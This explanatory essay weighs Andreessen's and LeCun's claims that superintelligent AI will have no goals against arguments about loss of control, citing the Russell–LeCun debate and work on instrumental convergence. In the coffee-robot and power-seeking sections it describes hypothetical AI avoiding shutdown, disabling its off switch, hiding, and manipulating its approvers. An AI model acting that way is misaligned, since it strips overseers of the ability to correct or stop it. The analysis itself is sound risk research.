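# The accelerationist claim that superintelligent AI will be a tool without goals

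## What does it mean to say that a superhuman AI will want nothing?

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), accelerationism is the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible because the harm from delay outweighs the risks. Its opponents include researchers who fear that people could lose control of a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people in nearly all intellectual work. Some accelerationists reply that these researchers misunderstand what a machine is. They say that a machine will want nothing, however capable it becomes, and so will remain a tool controlled by whoever uses it.

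Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun have popularized different versions of this reply. Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, holds that AI has no goals because it consists of mathematics and code. LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta who helped develop modern neural networks, holds that AI should have goals, but only those that people build into it. One of these positions could be true and the other false.

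### The worry that the claim answers

People inside the AI companies now also voice the fear of losing control. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published an essay on the difficulty of aligning an AI's goals and values (Parekh, 2026, *AI: OpenAI’s ‘Alien Mind’ Essay*). The same week, news came out that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, was leaving the industry. He feared that the companies were racing to build self-improving systems that nobody would be able to control, and he thought that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

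Stripped of its details, the argument behind such fears runs as follows:

1. Companies will build AI that plans better than people do and is better at getting things done.
2. Such an AI will steer towards some outcome.
3. That outcome may differ from the one its makers or users had in mind, because instructions leave things out and training shapes behaviour imprecisely.
4. Switching the AI off would prevent the outcome, and an AI that plans better than people may foresee the attempt and get round it.

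People may therefore lose control of the AI even though nobody meant any harm. A reader can reasonably doubt any of the steps, but none of them assumes that the machine is alive, conscious or malicious. The argument depends only on the steering in step 2 and the mismatch in step 3. Anyone who answers that AI will want nothing is denying one of those two steps, and it matters which one.

### Tools, agents and two senses of "goal"

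Much of the quarrel comes from words with more than one meaning. A ride to the airport is enough to illustrate all of them.

A tool responds to a request and leaves a person to choose and carry out any actions. A satnav is a tool because it displays a route and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal. A driverless taxi is an agent because it picks the lane, brakes for cyclists and finds a way round a closed road. The distinction has little to do with intelligence, since a satnav with perfect information about every road on earth would still be a tool.

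A goal, in the functional sense, is an outcome that a system steers towards by changing its actions when circumstances change, whether or not it feels anything. A driverless taxi has the goal of reaching the airport if it takes another road whenever one is closed. A stone rolling downhill has no such goal, because it just stops when it hits a wall. A want, in the felt sense, is a desire that someone experiences, like that of the taxi's passenger, who is late and dreads missing a flight. The argument about losing control does not depend on whether a machine could ever want something in the felt sense.

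Goals also differ in where they come from. An assigned goal is one that a person gives the system through an instruction or a designed objective, as the passenger does by typing in the address. A goal of the system's own is a functional goal that nobody assigned and that the system picked up in training or formed while acting. A system can have such a goal without having an inner life or rebelling. For example, suppose the taxi company trains its software on passenger ratings, and people in one district rate their rides harshly. The software might come to avoid that district by refusing fares or taking long detours, even though no engineer asked for this and no line of code mentions the district.

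Saying that an AI "will want nothing" can mean that it will have no feelings, that it will pursue no goals at all, or that it will pursue only the goals people have given it. Most of the confusion comes from switching between these meanings.

### What the claim does for the case for speed

Andreessen wrote his best-known statement of the claim for a political purpose. He told an interviewer in June 2023 that a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington and Brussels, and that demands for regulation had gone so far that he had to respond (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

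In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) considers five dangers: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, produce crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He says the first four are not real. He rejects the first because, he argues, AI is not alive and so has no goals. He accepts that people may misuse AI, but thinks this danger is manageable because the law already forbids hacking, theft and bioweapons, and defenders can use AI too. He then adds a danger of his own, that China will win the AI race, and concludes that companies should be free to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can".

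Four months later, Andreessen (2023) made the other half of the case, that waiting does harm, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He says he believes in accelerationism, which he defines as the deliberate propulsion of technological development. He writes that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, so any slowing of AI will lead to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder".

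The two essays show why so much depends on the machine having no goals. If the danger is misuse, then more AI in good hands is part of the remedy, and building it quickly is a form of defence. But even a careful and well-meaning owner can lose control of his own machine by accident, and the faster he builds it, the less time he has to find the fault. Andreessen's argument about China also depends on the machine having no goals. He borrows his slogan for the race, "We win, they lose", from Ronald Reagan, and assumes that the winner will control what it has built.

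An accelerationist could drop the claim that superintelligent AI will have no goals, accept some chance of losing control, and still argue that delay would do more harm. But they would then have to weigh the lives that faster progress would save against the probability of a catastrophe, and nobody can estimate either with much confidence. Andreessen avoids this comparison by calling the fear of a killer AI a category error, like worrying about a toaster's ambitions, so on his view there is no probability to estimate.

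Andreessen also can't argue that AI will be too weak to matter. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) pointed out that those who want a pause and those who oppose any limits agree that AI is vastly powerful and will decide civilisation's fate. A separate camp, many of them academics, dismissed both sides as peddling hype. Andreessen's manifesto predicts an "intelligence takeoff" and describes AI as a universal problem solver, so his case for safety has to rest on AI's lack of goals and its owners' control over it.

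Andreessen uses "tool" more loosely than the definition above. He classes AI with fire and rocks, which people can use well or badly. A driverless taxi is also a tool in that sense, because people made it and own it, but calling it a tool doesn't settle whether it can go wrong without anyone intending harm. In the manifesto, he even accepts the critics' complaint that machines make decisions for people. He calls it "undoubtedly true" but says the freedom that comes with material abundance more than makes up for it. That may be a fair trade, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a tool leaves decisions to its user.

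Not every investor agreed with Andreessen. Within days, the venture firm Point Nine published a reply, *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, which endorses everything his essay says about AI's benefits but disagrees with the rest. Few of his critics have his access to government, though, and that access makes the argument about whether machines can have goals also an argument about legislation. Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), a Polish profile, relays a Bloomberg report that White House officials and Republican advisers in Congress call Andreessen Horowitz before they do anything related to AI. A former official told Bloomberg that the firm's chief lobbyist has in practice a veto over proposed rules, which the White House denies. The profile also cites the *New York Times* as reporting that the firm and its founders have made more than $115 million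 in political donations in the current election cycle, the largest disclosed total of any donor.

### Three claims in one slogan

The slogan that AI will want nothing tends to combine three claims that rule out different things. The first is that AI has no goals because it is not alive. The second is that AI will have only the goals that people give it. The third is that intelligence brings no drive to dominate.

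Andreessen says that AI has no goals because it is not alive. In the felt sense of "goal", this would rule out a machine that hates people, resents its work or dreads being switched off, like the robots in films. But the argument about losing control would still stand, because the driverless taxi steers for the airport even if we grant that it feels nothing. In the functional sense, the claim is far stronger. A machine that steers towards nothing cannot steer towards the wrong thing, so accidents of the feared kind would be impossible, but so would driverless taxis. Andreessen needs the functional sense to reach his conclusion, while his reason, that AI is not alive, is most persuasive in the felt sense. He still needs an argument that connects the two.

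LeCun says that AI will have only the goals people give it. An AI with assigned goals still has goals and acts on them, so in the functional sense his claim contradicts Andreessen's claim that AI will have none. If LeCun is right, no AI will develop a goal of its own, and the taxi will never learn to avoid a district. But someone could still assign a harmful goal, which is misuse again, or assign a harmless goal badly. For example, an office manager who tells the night cleaner to clear every desk means the coffee cups, not the signed contracts, and relies on the cleaner to know that. LeCun's answer is a proposed design in which fixed constraints, called guardrails, limit every plan the AI makes.

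LeCun's claim is also narrower than Andreessen's. If being lifeless keeps a machine from having goals, then no machine can have them, whoever builds it. LeCun is describing how AI would behave if engineers built it properly, so even if he is right, an AI built another way might have goals that nobody assigned it.

Both men hold that intelligence brings no drive to dominate. This is the most modest of the claims and the easiest to accept, since plenty of very clever people have no wish to run anything. It counters the careless inference that an AI smarter than us would be hungry for power, but the four-step argument does not depend on that inference. A property developer may buy a whole street because a project requires the land, without any desire to dominate the neighbours. Similarly, a machine with no desire for power might seek money or access because they help with whatever else it is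 doing, a possibility that researchers call instrumental convergence. A drive to dominate could also come from something other than intelligence, such as the training.

Of the three claims, only Andreessen's, read in its functional sense, would rule out accidents by itself. LeCun's also requires that people can say what they want precisely enough for a superhuman planner to act on it safely. The claim about domination requires that no other goal could ever give a machine reason to resist people, which is most of what is in dispute.

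### Who holds the claim, and who does not

Not all accelerationists make these claims, and some people who make one of them are not accelerationists. LeCun has argued against slowing AI down, and *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that in May 2026 he attacked company heads for warning about mass unemployment. Others have called him an accelerationist. In a Canadian parliamentary exchange (openparliament.ca, *On effective accelerationism, would you say yes or no?*), the questioner treats effective accelerationism as a mantra of Andreessen and LeCun. LeCun himself seems not to have publicly accepted or rejected the name, so it is safer to call him only an opponent of slowdowns.

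Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022. Its best-known founder wrote as "Beff Jezos". Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* identifies him as Verdon, a theoretical physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google X and then started a computing company, Extropic. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, among the technology figures whose attention the movement caught, some of whom added "e/acc" to their online names. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* noted that Andreessen did so. His manifesto names Beff Jezos and another founder, Bayeslord, among its "patron saints".

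The founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, suggests that the founders don't share his view of AI as a tool. It appeared on the Beff Jezos newsletter in July 2022 and starts from thermodynamics. The founders hold that matter tends to arrange itself so as to capture energy and preserve itself, that life is one result, and that intelligence is a further refinement that helps living things find patterns useful for acquiring resources. They think civilisation should follow this tendency and grow. They profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and some of them, Beff included, call themselves post-humanists. They think intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars, and that a species that fears "evolutionary forks" from itself stands in the way of something higher.

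This view is nearly the opposite of Andreessen's. He compares AI to a toaster, while the founders expect intelligence to become conscious once it passes a certain scale and predict that unconscious "zombie" intelligences will lose out to conscious ones. He says that machine intelligence comes without the struggle for survival, whereas they tie intelligence to acquiring resources from the start. They do so in a sketch about evolving systems in general, with no particular AI model in mind. They argue for speed because they think varied, competing markets work better than central control, which they consider practically impossible in a system as chaotic as a civilisation. That argument does not require AI to lack goals, so proof that an AI had goals of its own would be a serious problem for Andreessen but would not greatly surprise the founders.

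Among officials, David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has recently come closest to making this claim. In an August 2025 post, he wrote that AI models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function" (the quantity a system works to maximise). He added that models needed context and heavy prompting, and that people had to check the results. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) endorsed the post. Fortune (2025) traced part of the argument to the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who calls AI a "middle-to-middle" technology because a person is needed at the beginning and end of the job. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 Sacks was warning that pessimism about AI could cause America to lose the AI race.

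Sacks denied that AI has goals of its own, so his remark is closer to LeCun's claim than to Andreessen's. But he was describing the models of 2025, and the word "still" leaves open whether later models will have goals. He was also arguing that people had oversold AI's powers, and in the same post he called artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI on a par with people) overhyped.

Andreessen cannot appeal to the machine's limits in this way. On January 1, 2026, his firm re-posted the podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto, which suggests it has not disowned the argument. That May, according to TechRadar's *We crossed that about 3 months ago*, Andreessen told Joe Rogan that AGI had arrived about three months earlier and that an AI's answer was better than almost any expert's 99% of the time. If he is right about that, his claim that AI has no goals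 already has to hold for machines as intelligent as people.

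## Does being "math and code" rule out having goals?

Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on June 6, 2023. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, put its length at nearly 7,000 words, but the argument that AI has no goals takes up only two short paragraphs. Much of the rest of his answer to the fear of killer AI is about the people who hold it, whom Andreessen likens to Prohibition-era Baptists and bootleggers and to an apocalypse cult. Point Nine objected that this presumably takes in Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton. Their eminence doesn't make them right, of course, and neither does Andreessen's rudeness make him wrong. Written out in full, his argument is this:

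1. AI is mathematics and code running on computers. It is a program like any other, which takes input, processes it and produces output.
2. A program is not alive, and will not come alive any more than a toaster will.
3. Only living things have goals, because billions of years of evolution have primed them to fight for survival.
4. So AI has no goals.
5. People build, own, use and control AI.
6. So AI will never decide to kill people, and anyone who fears that it will has made a category error.

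Andreessen writes that AI has no goals "because it's not alive". His reasoning depends on the assumption that only living things can have goals, which he never states outright.

A category error is the mistake of attributing to a thing a property that nothing of its kind could have, as in "Tuesday weighs four kilos." We can reject that statement without measuring anything. Saying that attributing goals to AI is a category error is therefore a very strong claim, because if it is correct, no discovery about how capable AI has become could show that AI has goals.

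### What a thing consists of and what it does

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that AI runs on mathematics and code, or that it isn't alive. They disagree about whether those facts rule out goals. An aircraft's autopilot also runs on code, and it holds a course through a crosswind. A person consists mostly of water, carbon and a few other ingredients, none of which has goals. Andreessen would need some further reason why chemistry can produce goals and code can't, and he offers none beyond his remark about evolution.

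The phrase "like any other" also overstates how much language models resemble ordinary programs. In an ordinary program, a programmer has written the rule behind each output and can look it up. With a language model, engineers write a training procedure, which sets billions of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can simply read as instructions. The model is still a program, but its makers can't tell what it will do just by reading what they wrote.

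Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay on his website, noticed that Andreessen's description of AI keeps changing. Early on, Andreessen promises every child a tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate", with the "machine version of infinite love". Some pages later, he says AI is only code and wants nothing. Jacobs calls this a bait and switch, although, like Andreessen, he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone.

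Andreessen could reasonably call a tutor compassionate because it behaves as a compassionate person would, even if it feels nothing. Such a tutor slows down when the child is upset and tries another explanation when the first one fails. But a tutor that keeps trying explanations until the child understands is steering towards an outcome. If behaviour is enough to make a machine compassionate, it is hard to see why it isn't enough to give the machine a goal.

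### The toaster, the thermostat and the chess engine

A cheap toaster heats bread for a fixed two minutes. It leaves a frozen slice cold in the middle and burns a thin one, because nothing in it responds to the state of the bread. Andreessen is right that a toaster like this has no goals, and it lacks them even in the functional sense.

A thermostat steers towards an outcome, in a very small way. It compares the temperature of a room with a setting, say 20 degrees, and switches the heating on below that and off above it. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer, and if thirty guests arrive, it runs less. Engineers have used the word "purpose" for this since at least 1943, when Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tied purposeful behaviour to feedback, in which a system corrects itself by the gap between its current state and the state it is heading towards.

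Neither appliance is alive or evolved, yet one of them steers and the other doesn't. So life can't explain the difference, and things that aren't alive can have goals in the functional sense.

The thermostat also shows how a machine's goal can differ from what its maker intended. If someone puts a mug of hot tea under the sensor, the heating stays off while the room gets colder. The thermostat steers towards a reading on the sensor, which keeps the room warm only while the reading matches the room's temperature.

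Still, a thermostat has just one thing it can do. If the boiler breaks, it goes on sending the same useless signal. A chess engine has many more options. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. It lists the moves it could make.
2. For each move, it lists the opponent's possible replies, then its own replies to those, and so on to some depth.
3. It gives each final position a score, V, which is higher the better the position is for the engine.
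4. It assumes that the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the engine, and it picks the move whose worst result is best.

A chess engine that searches only one move m and one reply r ahead chooses the m that maximises min V(m, r), where the minimum is taken over all replies. Suppose the engine could capture a knight, worth three points, but the opponent could then take its queen, worth nine. The worst result of that capture is −6. A pawn move leaves the engine at +1 even after the opponent's best reply, so it moves the pawn. If the opponent then blocks the pawn, the engine runs the calculation again and may bring up a rook instead, even though nobody wrote a rule for what to do when that pawn is blocked.

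A chess engine is math and code, and it computes which moves will lead toward a win. A spectator who knows only that the engine plays to win can predict that it will respond to a blocked attack with another and that a weak player will lose to it, even without being able to predict its next move. This kind of prediction matters to anyone who might need to stop a machine, because they want to know what it will do when something gets in its way.

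The engine is also harmless. Unplugging the computer would make it lose the game, but it does nothing to prevent this because its calculations cover only the chessboard and the legal moves. So a functional goal isn't dangerous by itself. The danger depends largely on how much of the world a system's calculations cover and which actions it can take. Andreessen could have argued that AI is safe because it resembles a chess engine in this respect. That would have been better than his argument that AI isn't alive, but it would have been a claim about particular systems, and people would have had to check it for each new one.

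### Are a machine's purposes only borrowed?

Andreessen could still say that a chess engine doesn't *really* have the goal of winning. Philosophers have debated this for decades, but he offers no argument for it.

In 1971, the philosopher Daniel Dennett used chess computers to distinguish three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, you work from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, you assume it will work as designed, which is how most people deal with a toaster. From the intentional stance, you treat it as having beliefs and desires and work out what it would be rational for it to do. Nobody can follow the voltages in a strong chess computer, and even its programmers can't follow the millions of positions it goes through. But if you assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, you can predict that it will take a queen you leave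 undefended. Dennett went further and held that when this method works reliably and in detail, there is no deeper question about whether the thing truly has desires.

John Searle thought that computers have no purposes of their own, only those of the people who make and use them, much as the ink on a page means something only because people read it that way. In 2014 he applied this argument to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to spread the fear of losing control of AI. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes his verdict that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Levine's *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* summarises his view as being that computers have no will and so pose no danger unless people misuse them, as they can misuse fire.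 Andreessen reached the same conclusion nine years later and also compared AI to fire.

Unlike Andreessen, Searle gave an argument for this claim, which Preston calls the "observer-relativity" argument. Computation, by definition, is the handling of 0s and 1s. But a chip contains only voltages, and being a 0 or a 1 is not a physical property. Somebody has to assign these symbols to the voltages, and somebody else could assign them differently. So the chip computes only relative to a person who interprets it as computing. In a letter praising Searle's review, McGinn (2014) wrote that much contemporary talk about computers confuses information that exists independently of observers with information that people project onto things.

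Even if all of this is right, and a chess program plays chess only because people treat certain voltages as bishops, Searle accepted that the voltages change whether or not anyone interprets them. So do the things the program is connected to. If everyone in a house forgot what a thermostat was, the radiators would still come on when an open window cooled the room. How a machine would respond to changed circumstances is a fact about the machine, even if "computation" describes how people see it.

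Searle objected that this way of talking attributes goals too easily, because one could also say that water tries to get to the bottom of a hill. But water never climbs a ridge to reach a deeper valley on the far side. A chess engine does the equivalent when it gives up a queen to force checkmate six moves later. The two behave differently regardless of how an observer interprets them.

Dennett also doubted that a purpose is less real because it comes from someone else. He imagined someone who wants to spend several centuries frozen in a capsule and builds a robot to look after it. The robot must find energy and keep the capsule out of danger, and all its purposes come from the sleeper. But the sleeper can't foresee what the robot will meet, so the robot has to make its own plans, perhaps including deals with other robots. Dennett suggested that people are in much the same position as the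 robot, with their genes in place of the sleeper. If purposes that come from elsewhere aren't real, then human purposes aren't real either.

The comparison between the sleeper and genes is open to challenge, because only the sleeper had intentions. But even if the comparison fails, the story raises a practical problem, since the sleeper can be the source of every purpose the robot has and still be unable to predict what it will be doing in two hundred years.

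If a machine's purposes can only be borrowed from people, it is hard to explain where the taxi software got the purpose of avoiding a district, since nobody asked it to do that. Searle could reply that the software has no purpose there and merely behaves in a certain way, but the passengers still can't get a ride home.

### Why behaviour is enough for the risk argument

Searle anticipated this objection. He agreed that only behaviour matters when a computer flies a plane or drives a car. But he argued that a worry about malicious superintelligence depends on the malice being real, and that real malice requires consciousness.

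He may well be right about malice. But Hibbard, a computer scientist, answered that he had the matter backwards, since the danger of AI lies in what it does. Hibbard pointed out that Google had gone to great lengths to make its driverless cars safe, though nobody had suggested that the cars were malicious. He also described two faults that more capable machines might develop, neither of which requires the machine to feel anything about anybody. A machine could deceive itself about its own observations, as if the thermostat had put the mug of tea under the sensor. It could also alter whatever approves of its actions, including people if they do the approving.

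In *Searle vs Bostrom*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter complained that Searle generalises from a spell-checker to every possible computer, and that his argument doesn't show that machines can't have "motivation" in the sense Bostrom needs. *Searle vs Bostrom* also quotes someone, apparently the philosopher David Chalmers, as saying that systems whose outputs look superintelligent would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent.

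A controller might keep a reservoir at a set level by pumping water from a river. In a drought it pumps harder, and in a bad enough drought it empties the river. Everything Andreessen says about AI is true of the controller: it is code, it isn't alive, and it belongs to a water company. It has no hostility toward fish, and it would be silly to say it decided to kill them, but emptying the river kills them anyway.

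The weak point in the argument is the inference that an AI without intentions poses no danger. One post in *Eliciting responses to Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World"* objects to this inference. Andreessen makes it look natural by choosing the most human version of the fear, in which an AI develops "a mind of its own" and forms the intention to kill. Most of the researchers he is answering fear something closer to the reservoir controller, but much better at finding water and much harder to switch off.

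### Ownership is not control

The water company can switch the pumps off, so Andreessen's premise about control matters here. He conflates four different things when he writes that people build, own, use and control AI. People can build and own a machine without controlling it, because control depends on being able to see what the machine is doing and stop it in time.

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel published a reply on June 13, a week after the essay. He called it obviously false that you will completely control any system you build, and thought that someone with Andreessen's programming background should know better. One of his examples was Chernobyl, whose builders did not want a meltdown.

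In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on its servers but missed one. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the system then sent more than four million orders when it had 212 to fill, and the firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight owned the program and employed the people who had written it, but when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the servers where it worked, they made things worse.

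However, the example also supports Andreessen's position. Knight stopped the program within the hour, because the program did nothing to prevent it. Nearly all faulty software has been like this, which is a fair reason to expect people to regain control of a faulty program. But this record does not include programs that could foresee being stopped, which are the kind in dispute.

The premise was also easier to accept in June 2023, when most people knew AI as a chatbot that answered a question and then waited for the next one. Andreessen still sees AI in much the same way. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, Andreessen and Rogan (2026) discussed AI agents, but also his view that AI mainly augments human thinking.

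### What the critics still owe him

Andreessen's second complaint, that predictions of disaster lack evidence, is better than his first. He asks the people who make them what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that danger was near. He says he hears little in reply except "You can't prove it won't happen!" Asking for a test fits awkwardly with the charge of a category error, since a nonsensical claim can't be tested, but one can consistently hold that an idea is nonsense and that, if it isn't, it lacks evidence.

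He is right to be wary, because saying that a machine wants something often misleads people. Someone who says that their printer hates them can't predict the next paper jam any better than someone who doesn't. With enough ingenuity, people can invent a goal to fit almost anything a machine does. The word "want" also suggests a whole human character. A chess engine doesn't gloat, get bored or care whether there will be another game, so a person who takes "it wants to win" too literally will expect many things that never happen.

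Chatbots make this worse because they produce sentences about wanting. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Jacobs predicted that Andreessen would dismiss this as a model processing language, and that would be largely fair. The words "I love you" are no evidence that the model was steering towards anything. Roose also reported that the chatbot kept returning to the subject when he tried to change it, which is slightly better evidence but still weak, since a model trained to continue a text will tend to go on in the same way.

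An experimenter can at least test whether a system has a goal in the functional sense, without taking a view on whether machines feel. The test is to block the route the system usually takes to an outcome, see whether it finds another, and then block that one in a different way. A system that reaches the same outcome by several routes nobody showed it probably has the goal, while one that gives up or repeats the same failed step probably doesn't.

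Such tests meet only part of Andreessen's demand. They can show what an existing system steers towards, but the gravest warnings are about systems nobody has built yet. Anyone who issues these warnings should be able to say what kind of goal they expect, how training would produce it, and which early signs would count for or against their prediction, not just that a frightening program is conceivable.

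Andreessen should also answer his own questions. If some behaviour would convince him that an AI had a goal, then whether AIs have goals is a question of evidence, and it isn't a category error to think one might. But if he would reject any such evidence because a machine is never alive, then his claim doesn't predict how any machine will behave, and a government can't rely on it when deciding what to permit.

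His argument has some force against the idea that machines feel. A model's ability to plan is not by itself a reason to think that it longs for anything or dreads being switched off. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever have such feelings, and calling it code doesn't settle that either. But finding out whether a system will steer towards an outcome, and which one, requires looking at how people built and trained it and at what it does when something blocks its way. The remark about evolution could support the more modest claim that machines with goals would still lack the animal urge to survive and dominate, which is compatible with saying that a chess engine tries to win.

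## Would an AI without evolved drives still seek power?

In September 2019, LeCun and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued for this more modest claim in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They wrote that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in our ancestors, often violent primates whose intelligence helped them rise in the group and leave more offspring. But they argued that intelligence is only a means, like horns or sharp claws, and doesn't make its owner want to dominate.

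Zador and LeCun found support in other clever animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance at all. They concluded that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. In their view, natural selection gave animals a survival instinct because it helped them survive and breed. AI never went through natural selection, so they argued that it had no need for such an instinct and that its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

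This is a better argument than Andreessen's, because it allows machines to have goals and gives a reason to expect them to lack one in particular. The elephants and orangutans are good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't produce a drive to dominate. But they don't show that only evolution could lead a system to protect itself or gather power.

### How an ordinary goal could do the work of a drive

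Parents who have no idea what their daughter will want to do at thirty still tell her to learn to read, look after her health and save some money. They know that money will help with almost anything she decides to do, even if she has no instinct for saving.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied the same reasoning to machines in 2008, as did Bostrom in 2012. Bostrom defined instrumental convergence as the claim that some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The philosopher Tarsney lists the usual candidates in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025): staying in operation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, acquiring resources and information, improving one's own thinking, and keeping options open. Most of these are forms of power, meaning the ability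 to affect what happens.

Nothing on this list requires testosterone, or even a dislike of being switched off. The theory does require a system that has a goal and plans well enough to see what would help achieve it. It is therefore consistent with what Zador and LeCun say about elephants, and contradicts only their further conclusion that a machine without a survival instinct won't act to survive.

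### Russell's coffee robot

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. An onlooker later copied the thread into *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A commenter named Elliot Olds began by saying that LeCun had never answered the instrumental argument. He wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it from making money.

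Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, then described a toy problem. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and p is the chance that the human switches the robot off before it gets back. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. So the best plan includes pressing the button whenever p is above zero, even if p is one in a million. Russell stressed that the robot has no hatred, no desire for power and no built-in survival instinct.

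Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun that year, asked him to reply. LeCun gave five answers:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. A competent designer would include a way to add terms to the objective when unforeseen bad behaviour appears, much as education and laws shape what people want.
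4. Any machine is open to physical attack, however intelligent it is. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
5. People could build a second machine solely to neutralise the first, and it would win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

LeCun didn't dispute Russell's arithmetic. He said he understood instrumental convergence, but that it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines yet foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He later added that cars without brakes would kill people too, but that nobody builds them.

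His remedy works in the toy problem. Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty, c, if the robot switches off the human. Pressing the button is now worth 1 − c. The robot leaves the human alone whenever c is larger than p, and any sensible designer would make c very large.

Zador raised a different objection. He asked why harming people would be the best plan, since people would retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. He added that a robot too powerful to be threatened by retaliation would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that he was also trying to avoid a robot that nobody could ever switch off.

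Zador's forcefield shows a gap in LeCun's remedy. If the robot can block its switch without hurting anyone, it avoids the cost c and still gets its full reward of 1. The designer can penalise that too, but then the robot may do better by hiding until the coffee is ready. Each new penalty blocks one route, and someone has to anticipate the next before the robot finds it. Richard Mallah, another participant, similarly wrote that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective.

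Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher, asked why anyone would build machines that aren't aligned with human values. Russell said that people do it all the time, citing social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell said this supported his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system connected to billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable because people had corrected the bad effects after they appeared.

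Both men could fairly cite the Facebook example. Facebook had many capable engineers and still chose a poor objective, which it then replaced. But the software, like Knight Capital's, did nothing to stop people from fixing it.

LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other too. That seems doubtful as a general rule. People study for years to pass accountancy exams, though they have no hardwired drive to pass them. They work harder for an instrumental goal when more of what they want depends on it, and orangutans, being solitary, may have little to gain from dominating each other.

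His remark that essentially no AI system was autonomous was a fair description of AI in 2019, before companies began training models to act as agents. He wrote that systems were trained in advance and then carried out their task without regard to the objective, so they couldn't come up with new ways to pursue it in the real world.

By the end of the thread, LeCun thought the two sides might agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. He still doubted that anyone would accidentally build a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had an objective nobody could modify. Bengio suggested that a 99.9% chance of solving the problem might satisfy LeCun and Zador but did not satisfy Russell. Bengio also worried that as systems become more powerful, a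 flawed objective becomes easier to exploit and does more harm, and people have less time to react.

In the article, the reason given for AI being safe was that it lacked a survival instinct. In the thread, LeCun relied instead on designers to foresee most problems and correct the rest. He may be right, but that is a claim about engineering and the competence of companies, and the fact that AI didn't evolve does not support it.

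### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Russell chose his robot's one objective to make his point. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) considers all the objectives a machine might have, and examines how many of them make it best to avoid shutdown.

In a simple example, a household robot can end up permanently in one of four states: switched off, in the kitchen, in the garage or in the garden. If it lets someone switch it off now, it stays off, but otherwise it can choose any of the other three. The robot's goal gives each state a score, and the robot heads for the state with the highest score it can reach. If each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest score, staying on is best for three quarters of goals. More generally, if staying on leads to n possible end states and shutdown leads to one, the share is n/(n + 1).

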